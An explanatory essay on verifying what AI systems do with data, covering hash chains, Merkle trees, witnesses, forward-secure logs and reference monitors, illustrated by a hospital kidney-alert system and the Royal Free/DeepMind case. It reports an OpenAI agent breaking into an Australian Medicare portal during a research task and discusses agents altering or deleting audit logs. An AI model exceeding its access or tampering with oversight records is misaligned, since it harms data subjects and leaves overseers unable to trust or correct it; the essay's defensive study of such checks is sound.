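# Separating computation from stored data, and tamper-evident audit trails, as ways to verify what an AI system did with data

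## What there is to verify, and who has to be trusted

Verifying what an AI system did with data means finding out which data it read, what it did with that data and what it kept, without taking the word of the organisation that runs it. Some designs keep stored data apart from the computation that uses it, so that each use either has to pass a controlled point or leaves nothing behind. Others keep a tamper-evident audit trail, which is a time-ordered record of what the system did in which later changes can be detected. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), a draft report for the US standards institute NIST, traces the core idea behind such trails to 1991, when a signed chain of information was used as a ledger that could show whether anyone had changed the documents in it. The recent interest in audit trails comes from AI systems that carry out long series of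 actions, which people struggle to reconstruct afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability as a principle for such systems, meaning that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify what the system did, both while it runs and later.

### A hospital and its questions

Take a hospital that lets an AI system read patients' blood results and alert a doctor when one of them suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. A technology company runs the system for the hospital. The hospital, a patient or a regulator may want to know:

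- Which records did the system read?
- What was each reading for?
- Did the company keep copies, including in backups and logs?
- Did it train a model on the records?
- If it promised to delete them, did it?

The operator is the company that runs the AI system and holds the logs. An auditor is anyone outside that company who checks a claim about the system, such as a regulator or a patient with a complaint.

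The example is based on a real case, with the AI added. In 2015 the Royal Free hospital trust in London gave Google's AI company DeepMind access to the health records of 1.6 million patients, for an app called Streams that would spot kidney injury. The trust did this without the patients' knowledge or consent and gave them no way to opt out, according to *Google DeepMind and class action lawsuit*, an account by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO ruled in *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust* (2017) that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Streams ran an existing NHS algorithm and involved no AI, according to Health Data Management's *Google’s DeepMind violated UK law in use of patient data*. The same report says that DeepMind claimed to need partial records of all the trust's patients going back five years,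 including people the hospital was no longer treating. For those people in particular, it is fair to ask what each reading of their records was for.

Outsiders usually learn what an AI system did with data from its operator, as a recent Australian case shows. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, an AI model that acts through tools such as file access, databases or code execution, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed the government agency responsible to say that the review had found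 no evidence of access to patient-level records, and offered supporting evidence. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. OpenAI's statement may well be true, but Australia's first answer about patient records, the point patients would care about most, was based on OpenAI's reading of its own records.

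### What testing the model can settle

An auditor cannot answer most of the hospital's questions by querying the model instead of checking the records. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and in ordinary use they stay fixed while the model answers. The system will process tomorrow's blood result in the same way whether the company deleted today's or copied it to another server.

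Training does change the weights. The usual test for whether a particular record was in the training data is membership inference, in which the auditor measures how well the model predicts the record and infers that it was included if the prediction is unusually good. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) point out that the auditor has to know how the same model would have behaved had it never seen the record. Otherwise nobody can say how often the test flags a record that wasn't used. Outsiders don't know the full training set and can't afford to retrain a large model without the record. Using material newer than the model for comparison doesn't solve this, because new material differs from old in ways unrelated to training.

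Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, consider a membership inference test used as evidence in court. They found that the test often flags records that merely resemble a training record, so the accused company can discredit the auditor by running it on similar records that were not in the training data. This problem seems likely to be serious for blood results, because many patients have nearly the same ones.

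Zhang and colleagues allow three exceptions: planted random markers, watermarked data, and long passages that the model reproduces word for word. To plant a marker, a publisher could add a random nine-digit number to an article before release. An auditor would later rank all one billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them. If the model was not trained on the article, the true number has at most a *k* in one billion chance of ranking in the top *k*, so an auditor who requires it to rank first has at most a one in a billion chance of making a false accusation. A hospital could similarly plant records of invented patients. A high rank for the planted data would be strong evidence of training, but a low rank would prove little, because a model can be trained on a record without memorising it. Neither result would show who read the real records or why.

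So the auditor needs evidence from outside the model.

### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every design for such evidence relies on two tools from cryptography. One is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common method, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 characters beginning 185f8db3. Even a small change to the input produces a fingerprint that looks unrelated, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

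Suppose the company's log contains the entry "09:14, blood result of patient 4071, read for kidney check", and the hospital stores the entry's hash that day. If the company later changes the time or the purpose, the hospital can recompute the hash and see that it no longer matches. The hospital then knows that the entry has changed, but not what it originally contained. The check works only because the hospital holds the hash. If the company had the only copy, it could change the entry and replace the hash with a new one that matches. Logs with millions of entries need a more compact version of this check. A Merkle tree covers the whole log with a single hash, and outside parties called witnesses keep that hash.

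A digital signature ties data to whoever signed it. The signer keeps a private key secret and hands out a matching public key. Software combines the hash of an entry with the private key to produce a number, and anyone with the public key can check that the number was made from that entry with that private key. Once the company has signed the 09:14 entry and handed it over, it can't plausibly deny having written it. The signature doesn't show that the entry is true, because the company could have signed a false one just as easily.

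### Keeping data and computation apart

In ordinary software, the component that processes data can also store it, so whoever runs the program can usually keep a copy. Separating computation from storage means preventing the processing component from storing the data. Designers do this in three places.

One option is to control access to the data. The hospital keeps the blood results on its own machines, the company sends its program there, and only the alerts leave. Each time the program asks to read data, the hospital can refuse the request or log it.

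Another is around the computation. The blood results do leave the hospital, but they go to a machine set up to return an answer and then keep nothing. It is hard for an outsider to know that the machine works this way, so designers use attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which software it is running.

The separation can also be built into the model's design. The company can keep patient records out of the weights and put them in a datastore, a collection that the model can search. It can then delete a patient's record like any other file. If the model had been trained on the record, the record's influence would be spread through the weights, with no single entry to remove.

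Separating computation from stored data leaves less to verify. If the results never leave the hospital, nobody has to ask what copies of them the company kept, though the alerts may still reveal some of what the results contain. Someone still has to record which results the program read and for what purpose, and the value of that record depends on properties that people often confuse with one another.

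### Four properties of a record

Suppose the company hands over a log of 40,000 readings. Every signature is valid, and every hash matches the one the hospital stored along the way. The hospital has then established the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries since it received their hashes. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades integrity protection from none, through append-only storage and chained hashes, to signatures, and treats integrity as the foundation for everything else an audit might conclude. That seems right, since a record that anyone can quietly edit supports no conclusion, but integrity alone doesn't establish those other conclusions.

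Completeness means that every relevant event was recorded. If an engineer copies the whole blood-test table through a maintenance account that bypasses the logger, the log gains no entry and every hash still matches. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case in which an agent's signed log holds three emails and passes verification, while the mail gateway shows four. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident recorder for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

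A log can be incomplete even when everyone involved is honest. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when several processes wrote to one log at the same time, entries vanished without any error. The log lost 9.66% of entries with two writers and 31.32% with eight. The paper also cites a definition of tamper-evident trails under which even gaps are detectable. This holds when someone removes an entry from a numbered sequence, but it can't hold for an event that never got a number.

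An entry can also be false. The 09:14 entry gives "kidney check" as the purpose, but the company may have read the result for a research project. Financial auditors test part of this, whether recorded events really happened, under the name "occurrence", and Zhao borrows the distinction between occurrence and completeness from their standards. Purpose is harder to check than occurrence, because another machine can observe that a reading took place, but the reason is usually known only from what the writer of the entry put down.

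An agent's record is usually written by its harness, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in all of them. When they made one harness write false entries as it ran, its hash chain still verified, because hashing protects whatever is written, true or false. Catching missing or false entries requires a second writer, a component outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events.

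Finally, judging compliance requires a rule as well as a record of conduct. Zhao proposes that, before looking at any evidence, the auditor fix the rule and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes each one, and the method of deciding. The auditor can then conclude that the records support the claim of compliance, contradict it, or leave it undecidable. A badly designed log will often leave it undecidable. Nian and colleagues show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if a rule says the company may read blood results only to look for kidney injury, an auditor can't test it without a field for purpose, even with 40,000 perfect entries. Good records also don't make conduct lawful. A flawless log at the Royal Free would have recorded the transfer of 1.6 million patients' records to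 DeepMind without their consent.

### What "immutable" means

Audit logs are often called immutable, which usually means that they are tamper-evident or hard to delete, as when a storage system blocks deletion until a set date. Almost nothing on a computer is literally immutable, because whoever controls the disks can overwrite or destroy what is on them.

Even blockchains, which are ledgers shared by many computers with blocks linked by hashes, are not strictly immutable. The January 2018 draft by Yaga and colleagues called them immutable in its first sentence, but the final version more accurately calls them "tamper evident and tamper resistant". An owner or consortium that decides who may take part in a blockchain can replace as many blocks as it likes. In an open blockchain, anyone with more than half of the block-producing power can produce blocks faster than everyone else and substitute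 another history.

Suleyman and Laurie (2017), in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit*, proposed a ledger for DeepMind's hospital work that would record every use of patient data and the reason for it. They claimed that nobody would be able to "quietly alter" an entry. Someone might still alter one, but the partner hospitals would be able to tell.

### Who might falsify the record

How good a design is depends on whom it has to withstand. An outside attacker who breaks into the company's systems will want to erase the traces. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives this as a main reason for tamper-resistant logs, since whoever takes over an agent could otherwise delete the evidence. In this case the company and the auditor both want the log intact, and the company can protect it by immediately sending each entry to a separate machine that the attacker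 hasn't reached.

The operator is much harder to guard against. It holds the log, the signing keys and the machines, so it can rebuild the entire log from the first entry and re-sign it, and the new log will pass verification. It can also leave the logger switched off. Precautions inside the operator's own systems don't protect the hospital against this, so the hospital has to rely on something the operator doesn't control, such as hashes the hospital stored itself.

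The AI system could also damage the log, since an agent with file access may be able to reach it. This could happen without any bad motive, for example if an agent told to free up disk space deleted a folder of old records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. The Australian case makes such tampering more plausible, since an agent that can get a government server to carry out its instructions without a password could presumably alter a log file on its own machine. The remedy is to keep the log where the agent's tools can't reach it, which the operator can do alone. This doesn't help where the harness copies the agent's own explanation into the log as the reason for an action, because the agent has then supplied that entry itself.

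Zhao treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party. This makes sense for the hospital, which can't see which of the two removed an entry. The company's own security staff need to distinguish between them, because a log the agent can't reach may be all the protection they want, even though it doesn't protect the hospital from the company.

Someone has to do the checking, and others have to trust whoever does. Suleyman and Laurie gave the job to "trusted institutions like hospitals or national bodies". They admitted that the concept of the ledger would fail if any software could touch the data without leaving an entry, and expected to need formal methods and expert audits of the code and the data centre to rule that out. Their choice of checker suits a hospital that worries about its supplier better than it suits a patient, who may also need protection from the hospital.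 Four months after they published the plan, the ICO ruled against the hospital involved.

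## How a log is made so that changes to it show

To check all 40,000 readings one by one, the hospital would have to store 40,000 hashes. Tamper-evident logs avoid this by linking the entries so that a single hash covers all of them.

### A chain of hashes

In a hash chain, the company's software hashes each new entry together with the hash from the step before. Call the first entry *X*₁, the second *X*₂ and so on. H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain is then:

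*C*₁ = H(*X*₁)

*C*ᵢ = H(*C*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *X*ᵢ) for every later entry

Take a log with three entries. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Hash in the log | Hash after an edit to entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:14, patient 4071, research project | a71f | 5c02 |
| 2. 09:15, patient 2210, kidney check | 93be | e6d8 |
| 3. 09:17, patient 0893, kidney check | 0d44 | b13a |

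Suppose the company wants to hide the research project and changes the purpose in entry 1 to "kidney check". Anyone who recomputes the first hash gets 5c02, but the log still has a71f. If the company replaces a71f with 5c02, the second hash stops matching, because the software computed 93be from a71f. If the company then replaces the second hash too, the third stops matching.

But the company can correct the third hash too, which leaves a valid chain with a false first entry. It could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute at the speed reported in *Agent Flight Recorder*, where the recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds to write a chained entry on an ordinary Apple computer. The hospital can detect the rewrite only if it wrote down the old final hash, 0d44, before the edit. That one hash is enough because it depends on all three entries.

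Many logs use a slightly different layout, in which each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. No later entry contains the hash of the last one, so the chain can't expose a change to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and the chain alone caught all of them except the edit and the deletion of the final entry.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) addresses the same problem for a service that certifies when a document existed. A client sends the service the document's hash and gets back a signed certificate, which also contains data from the previous client's certificate. Later the service tells the client who came next. Anyone who doubts the date can ask that next client for their certificate, check that it contains the first client's hash, and continue along the chain. The service can't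 back-date a document, because other clients already hold the certificates that would have to include its hash. The only fraud Haber and Stornetta thought was still possible was to prepare a fake chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

Publishing the latest hash widely makes it much harder to rewrite the chain. *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2020) describes how Surety, a company that has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas since 1995, printed its current hash in the New York Times. To rewrite the chain, Surety would also have had to change the newspapers in libraries.

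### A tree of hashes

A chain is an inefficient way to check a single entry. To show the hospital that entry 1 is in a log of a million entries, the company has to send everything that came after it, because the hospital must recompute every link up to the final hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that checking a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million takes about 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes, with a chain, compared with about 3 kilobytes with the paper's own design.

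The design uses a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, who introduced it in his 1979 thesis. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) brought trees into time-stamping. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                    top
             /               \
        h1234                 h5678
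        /    \                /    \
     h12      h34          h56      h78
     / \      / \          / \      / \
   h1   h2  h3   h4      h5   h6  h7   h8
```

Here h6 is the hash of entry 6, h56 is H(h5 ‖ h6), and so on up to the top hash, which is H(h1234 ‖ h5678).

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the hospital holds the top hash and the company claims that entry 6 reads "09:22, patient 1177, kidney check". The company sends the entry along with three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The hospital then:

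1. hashes the entry to get h6;
2. computes h56 from h5 and h6;
3. computes h5678 from h56 and h78;
4. computes the top hash from h1234 and h5678, and compares it with the one it holds.

If they match, entry 6 has not changed since the hospital received the top hash. To cheat, the company would need a different entry that led to the same top hash, which means finding two inputs with the same hash. Crosby and Wallach also put a 0 in front of each entry and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

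The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds one level. A million entries need about 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With 32-byte hashes, the proof is about 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's 3-kilobyte proofs were larger partly because each point in their tree also carried searchable labels.

A consistency proof shows that today's log still begins with everything that was in an earlier one. Suppose the hospital stored the top hash, H(h1234 ‖ h56), last week, when the log had six entries. The company now sends h1234, h56 and h78. The hospital recomputes last week's top hash from the first two and today's, H(h1234 ‖ H(h56 ‖ h78)), from all three. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged, because the same h1234 and h56 went into both. If the company had edited entry 2 in between, h1234 would have changed, and no single value of it would produce both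 top hashes.

Russ Cox's *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) gives the example of a log that grows from 7 entries to 13, where the consistency proof takes six hashes. It gives an upper limit of three hashes per level for such proofs if the server sends only hashes that it stores permanently. For a million entries, that is 60 hashes, or just under 2 kilobytes.

An auditor may also want every entry of a certain kind, for example every reading made for a purpose other than a kidney check. Crosby and Wallach extended the tree to support such searches. The software flags the relevant entries and every point in the tree that has a flagged entry below it. The hashes cover these flags, so the company can leave out whole unflagged branches and the auditor can verify from the top hash that each omitted branch was unflagged. This proves that the list contains every matching entry in the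 log, provided the software flagged the entries correctly when it added them. The proof doesn't cover readings that were never logged.

### Checkpoints and split views

The company makes a checkpoint by signing the top hash together with the number of entries. A hospital that holds a checkpoint for 40,000 entries can show a court that the company committed to exactly those entries. According to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*, the company can then disown the checkpoint only by claiming that someone had entirely compromised its system.

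The hospital keeps the latest checkpoint it has seen. Before accepting a newer one, it requires a consistency proof between the two. Someone has to carry out these checks because, as Crosby and Wallach point out, a logger that knows nobody will ever check a certain checkpoint can tamper with the entries that checkpoint covers. The auditor can check a random sample, though. If the company issues fifty false checkpoints and the auditor checks one checkpoint in ten at random, the company escapes detection only about one time in 200.

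A company that can tell its auditors apart can also cheat by keeping two logs and showing them different ones, which is called a split view. The hospital sees a log in which entry 6 is a kidney check, and the regulator sees one in which entry 6 is a research project. Both logs are valid and grow consistently, and every proof from either succeeds. *Agent Flight Recorder* forked a log at ten positions and found that neither the chain nor the tree detected any of the forks. The verifier detected all ten once it could compare the forked log with top hashes published outside the log.

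A split view is hard to keep up because once the hospital has seen the false log, it will accept only checkpoints that extend it. The company therefore has to maintain that log for as long as the hospital keeps checking. If the hospital and the regulator ever compare checkpoints, they will discover the split. Two signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different top hashes prove that the company kept two logs, and nobody has to read a patient record to check this. If the checkpoints cover different numbers of entries, the auditors can ask for a consistency proof, which the company cannot produce.

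### Witnesses and public blockchains

Hospitals and regulators may never compare checkpoints themselves, so a witness does it for them. In the simplest version, the witness, such as a university or an accounting firm, collects every checkpoint it sees and checks that they are consistent. In a stricter version, the witness signs a checkpoint only after verifying that it extends the last one the witness signed, and the hospital rejects any checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

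The number of signatures the hospital requires determines how many witnesses the company must corrupt to get two conflicting checkpoints accepted. If four of the five witnesses must sign each checkpoint, two conflicting checkpoints need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses must sign both. An honest witness never does this, so the company would have to corrupt three witnesses. If the hospital required only three signatures, corrupting one would be enough.

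The company shouldn't be able to choose witnesses who would lie for it. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed using the document's hash to select at random the users who must sign it. If a tenth of all users are willing to cheat and 20 must sign, a forger has to try about 10²⁰ documents on average before all the selected users are cheats. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a version without dedicated witnesses. Machines that keep logs regularly write each other's latest hash into their own logs, so that rewriting one log would contradict the others.

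All of this requires outside parties to keep taking part. In *Blockchain-Based Auditing of Transparent Log Servers*, Nguyen, Eisenbarth and colleagues propose using a blockchain because users have little incentive to exchange checkpoints among themselves. In this method, called anchoring, the log's operator publishes the top hash in a public blockchain, where anyone can look it up, while the entries stay private.

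The cost of anchoring depends heavily on the network. *Agent Flight Recorder* estimated it by measuring the computing charge and applying assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100, with one top hash per batch, came to $2.30 on a network that bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the system makes one entry a second, about the last 100 seconds of entries are always unanchored, and an intruder could still change them unnoticed. Smaller batches leave fewer entries exposed but cost more.

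According to Brömme's *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), an anchored hash shows only that a record existed in a certain form no later than the time of anchoring. It doesn't show who wrote the record, whether the record is true, or in what order events happened. The order of transactions in the blockchain can depend on fees and network delays, so the log still needs its own numbering.

A blockchain also may not expose a split view. The company could anchor one log at one address and a second log at another, then send the hospital to the first and the regulator to the second. To prevent this, *Agent Flight Recorder* requires the operator to announce its address in advance and treats the earlier of two conflicting anchors as valid. Its blockchain contract is about 30 lines long and only stores what it receives, so the auditor has to check whether the anchored hashes are consistent with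 each other. Someone also has to notice if the company stops anchoring for a week.

*Agent Flight Recorder* argues that a public blockchain is worth its cost when the parties have not agreed beforehand on anyone neutral. That seems right, and it counts against using one in the hospital's case, because the hospital and the company already have a contract in which they can name three witnesses. The witnesses would cost little and could refuse to sign an inconsistent checkpoint. A blockchain makes more sense for a dispute between two companies whose AI systems dealt with each other without such a contract.

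### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, the largest system of this kind, protects web browsing. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate in which a certificate authority vouches for the bank's identity. If an authority issues such a certificate to an impostor, the impostor can pose as the bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into Merkle-tree logs that anyone can read, so the bank can watch for certificates in its name that it never requested.

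Before adding a certificate, a log returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. Browsers accept the certificate based on such promises, so someone has to check later that the log included it on time. Chrome and Safari have rejected new public certificates without these promises since 2018, and Firefox has done so since 2025.

Newer logs publish their trees in fixed-size blocks, called tiles, that ordinary web caches can store. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* described this layout in 2019. A proof in a log of 100 million records requires downloading about 24 kilobytes of tiles. That is far more than the hashes alone would need, but the tiles are the same for everyone, so caches can serve them and the log's own server does much less work.

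In 2021 Andrew Ayer, who runs a service that monitors these logs, reported a mismatch in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. One bit in the hash of an entry was wrong, probably because of a hardware error, and the log had signed a top hash computed from it. Anyone who downloaded the entries and computed the top hash got a different result. DigiCert couldn't repair the log, because correcting the bit would have contradicted the signed top hash, and nobody can construct a certificate to match a wrong hash. The log had to stop taking new certificates. A stray bit and a fraud can produce the same kind of mismatch, so an auditor who finds one in the hospital's log should probably check the hardware before accusing the company.

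Certificate Transparency also has advantages that the hospital lacks. Certificates are public, so strangers can inspect every entry, which they couldn't do with blood results. Several organisations run logs, and browser makers can stop accepting logs from any that misbehave. The company in the example runs the only log of its own conduct, and the hospital may depend on its service too much to threaten to leave.

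### Erasing old keys

Witnesses protect only the entries covered by checkpoints they have received. An intruder who takes over the company's machine could alter the newer entries there before the next checkpoint is sent. Tagging each entry with a secret key doesn't help if the intruder can steal the key.

Forward security deals with this by changing the key after every entry and destroying the old one. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same secret key, *A*₀. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a tag, a keyed hash that nobody can produce without the key. Because the tag covers a hash chain, it also authenticates every earlier entry. The machine then computes the next key as *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ) and overwrites the old one.

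An intruder who breaks in just after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the key for entry 500 or any earlier one, and can't forge tags for those entries. The trusted machine still has *A*₀, so it can compute every key and check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with a key derived from *A*ⱼ, so the intruder can't read the old entries either, which would matter for patient records.

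The intruder can write anything from entry 501 onwards, with valid tags. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after the break-in. The intruder can also delete old entries, but this will show. If they delete entries 480 to 500, they can't fill the gap, because the keys needed to do so no longer exist. Cutting off the end of the log is harder to detect, because a shortened log looks like one that stopped early. Schneier and Kelsey's logging machine therefore writes a special closing entry when it finishes, and the trusted machine treats a log that ends without one as suspect.

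Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, describe a truncation attack on later designs that store their tags unencrypted beside the entries. An intruder deletes the most recent entries and puts back an older tag from the disk, and the shortened log passes verification. Their system, Nitro, keeps one running tag in memory and only occasionally saves an encrypted copy to disk, so there is no old tag for the intruder to put back.

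Another weakness is that ordinary logging software queues events and writes them out a moment later. An intruder who gains full control in that moment can remove the evidence of the break-in before it is tagged. Nitro tags each event inside the operating system's core as the event happens. By the time the intruder has control, Nitro has already overwritten the keys it used to tag the break-in.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named this kind of protection forward integrity in the 1990s. As Crosby and Wallach describe it, the logger is honest until some moment of failure, and forward integrity protects whatever it wrote before then. The hospital can't assume that the company starts out honest. A company that quietly keeps a copy of *A*₀ can regenerate every key and rewrite the log from the beginning. It could also keep an early key by accident, in a backup of the machine. Erasing keys protects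 the company and the hospital against intruders, but the hospital still needs witnesses to protect it against the company.

### Write-once storage

None of these methods keeps the original entry, so "research project" may be unrecoverable once the company overwrites it. Schneier and Kelsey note that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion; that requires hardware such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder couldn't erase the record over the network.

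Write-once storage preserves the entries, but a distant auditor can't use it to verify them. If the company owns the disc, it can write a second one with different contents and throw the first away. Many commercial products also enforce the write-once rule in software on ordinary disks, and an administrator with full access can bypass it. An auditor could detect a swapped disc at once by comparing its top hash with the one a witness holds. Having the hospital keep the disc would solve both problems, if the company sent each entry there as it was made.

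The two approaches are easy to combine. A branch of a Merkle tree never changes once it is full, so Crosby and Wallach could lay out their tree for append-only storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a hash chain on write-once storage as enough for a company's internal audits, where nobody needs protection from the company itself.

Write-once hardware can also slow the system down. Zhao and colleagues describe designs that send each event to write-once storage before letting the program continue. This leaves an intruder no time to interfere, but every program has to wait for the storage device. Cloud customers also often can't install special hardware.

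### How fast these logs run

Crosby and Wallach tested their tree on four million events from thirteen university servers, replayed twenty times to make 80 million. One processor core handled 1,750 events a second and spent 83% of its time signing the checkpoints. Moving the signing elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500 a second. They estimated that the rate would be about 17,000 if the logger signed only one checkpoint in sixteen. The servers had produced about ten events a second, far below even the slowest of these rates. The tree nearly doubled the storage, adding 13.6 gigabytes to a log of 14.

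The prototype could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent entries that were still in memory, but only 32 a second for entries scattered across the whole log, because it had to fetch them from a spinning disk. An investigation that starts a year after the event would mostly need the slower proofs. Faster modern storage should narrow the difference.

For AI systems, *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a delay of about 48 microseconds for most entries and about 30 milliseconds for every hundredth, when the recorder also prepares a blockchain transaction. This allows roughly 3,000 entries a second if logging pauses while each transaction is prepared. The delays would be negligible for a system that calls a tool about once a second.

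Recording every low-level operation of a busy server is much more demanding. Zhao and colleagues compared Nitro with earlier systems on machines with 36 logical processor cores, using seven heavy workloads such as a simulated mail server. They measured extra processor time and lost entries but did not report a rate of events per second. The best earlier tamper-evident system, QuickLog2, increased the processor time of the programs it monitored by 16% to 895%. Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better under heavy load and 2 to 10 times better in everyday use such as web browsing.

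Much of the gain came from giving each processor core its own key and running tag, so that cores don't have to wait to use a shared key and tag. Nitro also shrinks the entries before tagging them. In the mail-server test, they averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

The difference in lost entries may matter more to an auditor. Under the same heavy load, the other systems dropped between 31% and 98% of their log data, while Nitro lost almost none. If the software tags an entry and then drops it for lack of space, the tags no longer match the log, just as if an intruder had deleted the entry.

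## Keeping data in place and sending the computation to it

A company that writes its own log can leave out some of the times it read the data, even if the log resists later changes. The hospital can avoid relying on that log by keeping the blood results on its own machines and having the company send its program there. Every time the program reads the results, it has to go through the hospital's software, which writes the log.

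### One request from start to finish

Suppose the company's kidney program needs the blood results of patient 4071. All the hospital's records sit behind a single interface, and the request goes through six steps:

1. The program proves its identity by signing the request.
2. It states a purpose from a fixed list, here "kidney check", and names the data it wants. In this case that is a year of results for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail.
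3. The interface compares the request with the hospital's rules. One rule might let this program read the creatinine results of current patients for kidney checks. A request for an HIV test would fail, and so would a request about someone who left the hospital in 2012.
4. The interface logs the program, the purpose, the data, the time and the decision, even if it refuses. It does this before releasing anything. If the machine crashes halfway, the log may then list a reading that never took place, but it won't miss one that did.
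5. The program runs on a hospital machine with no connection to the outside and compares the new result with the older ones.
6. Someone or something reviews the answer before it leaves. Software can check that an alert contains only a patient number and a yes or no. A table of research results usually needs a person.

The steps are the same if the program is a large AI model. The design is attractive for AI because people can control which records a model can access without understanding how the model works.

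The stated purpose may still be false, but the rules limit which data someone can get by lying. A research project presented as a kidney check would get only the creatinine results of current patients. A similar rule at the Royal Free would have kept DeepMind from getting the records of people the hospital no longer treated. But the hospital would have had to write that rule, and it had agreed to share those records.

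The hospital can leave a reading out of this log but the company can't, so a patient who distrusts the hospital gains less from the design than the hospital does.

### The reference monitor

The underlying idea comes from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, since separate machines and extra clearances were expensive. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user who was authorised to use the system and could write programs for it. The company's kidney program is in much the same position at the hospital.

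Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. For the hospital, part of it might look like this:

| | Creatinine results | HIV tests | Access log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney program | read | nothing | nothing |
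| Ward doctor | read, write | read | nothing |
| Auditor | nothing | nothing | read |

The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- Every access must go through it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The last requirement matters because the other two are worth little if nobody can confirm that they are met. Anderson doubted that hiring experts to break in could substitute for this confirmation. Such teams can find flaws, but if they find none, the system's security is still unknown. Every team Anderson knew of had managed to break in.

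Anderson used the Honeywell HIS 635 computer to show how a real system falls short. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off, so some accesses went unchecked. The operating system didn't qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and attackers had already broken into it several times.

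A hospital can fail in the same ways. A maintenance account that reads the database directly breaks the first requirement. If the company's engineers have administrator rights on the hospital's server, they can tamper with the interface. The AI model can request data, but a small conventional program should decide whether the stated purpose is acceptable, because the third requirement calls for complete testing, which is impossible for a large model's answers.

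Anderson thought the machines of 1972 could already support a secure system for users who could only send queries. The danger was greater when users could run their own programs. Even the query system depended on trusting everyone who built or maintained it, because any of them could plant a hidden way around the checks. The concept also assumes that the system identifies its users correctly, that the hardware works, and that someone protects the building and communication lines.

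### DeepMind's Verifiable Data Audit

DeepMind's ledger was meant to control and record the use of data that had already left the hospital. In May 2016 a New Scientist report on the Royal Free's agreement with DeepMind led to national press coverage and the ICO's investigation, according to Digital Health's *Google’s DeepMind building health data audit tool to counter transparency fears* (2017). The Royal Free still signed a new five-year deal with DeepMind that November. DeepMind announced Verifiable Data Audit in March 2017, while the investigation was open.

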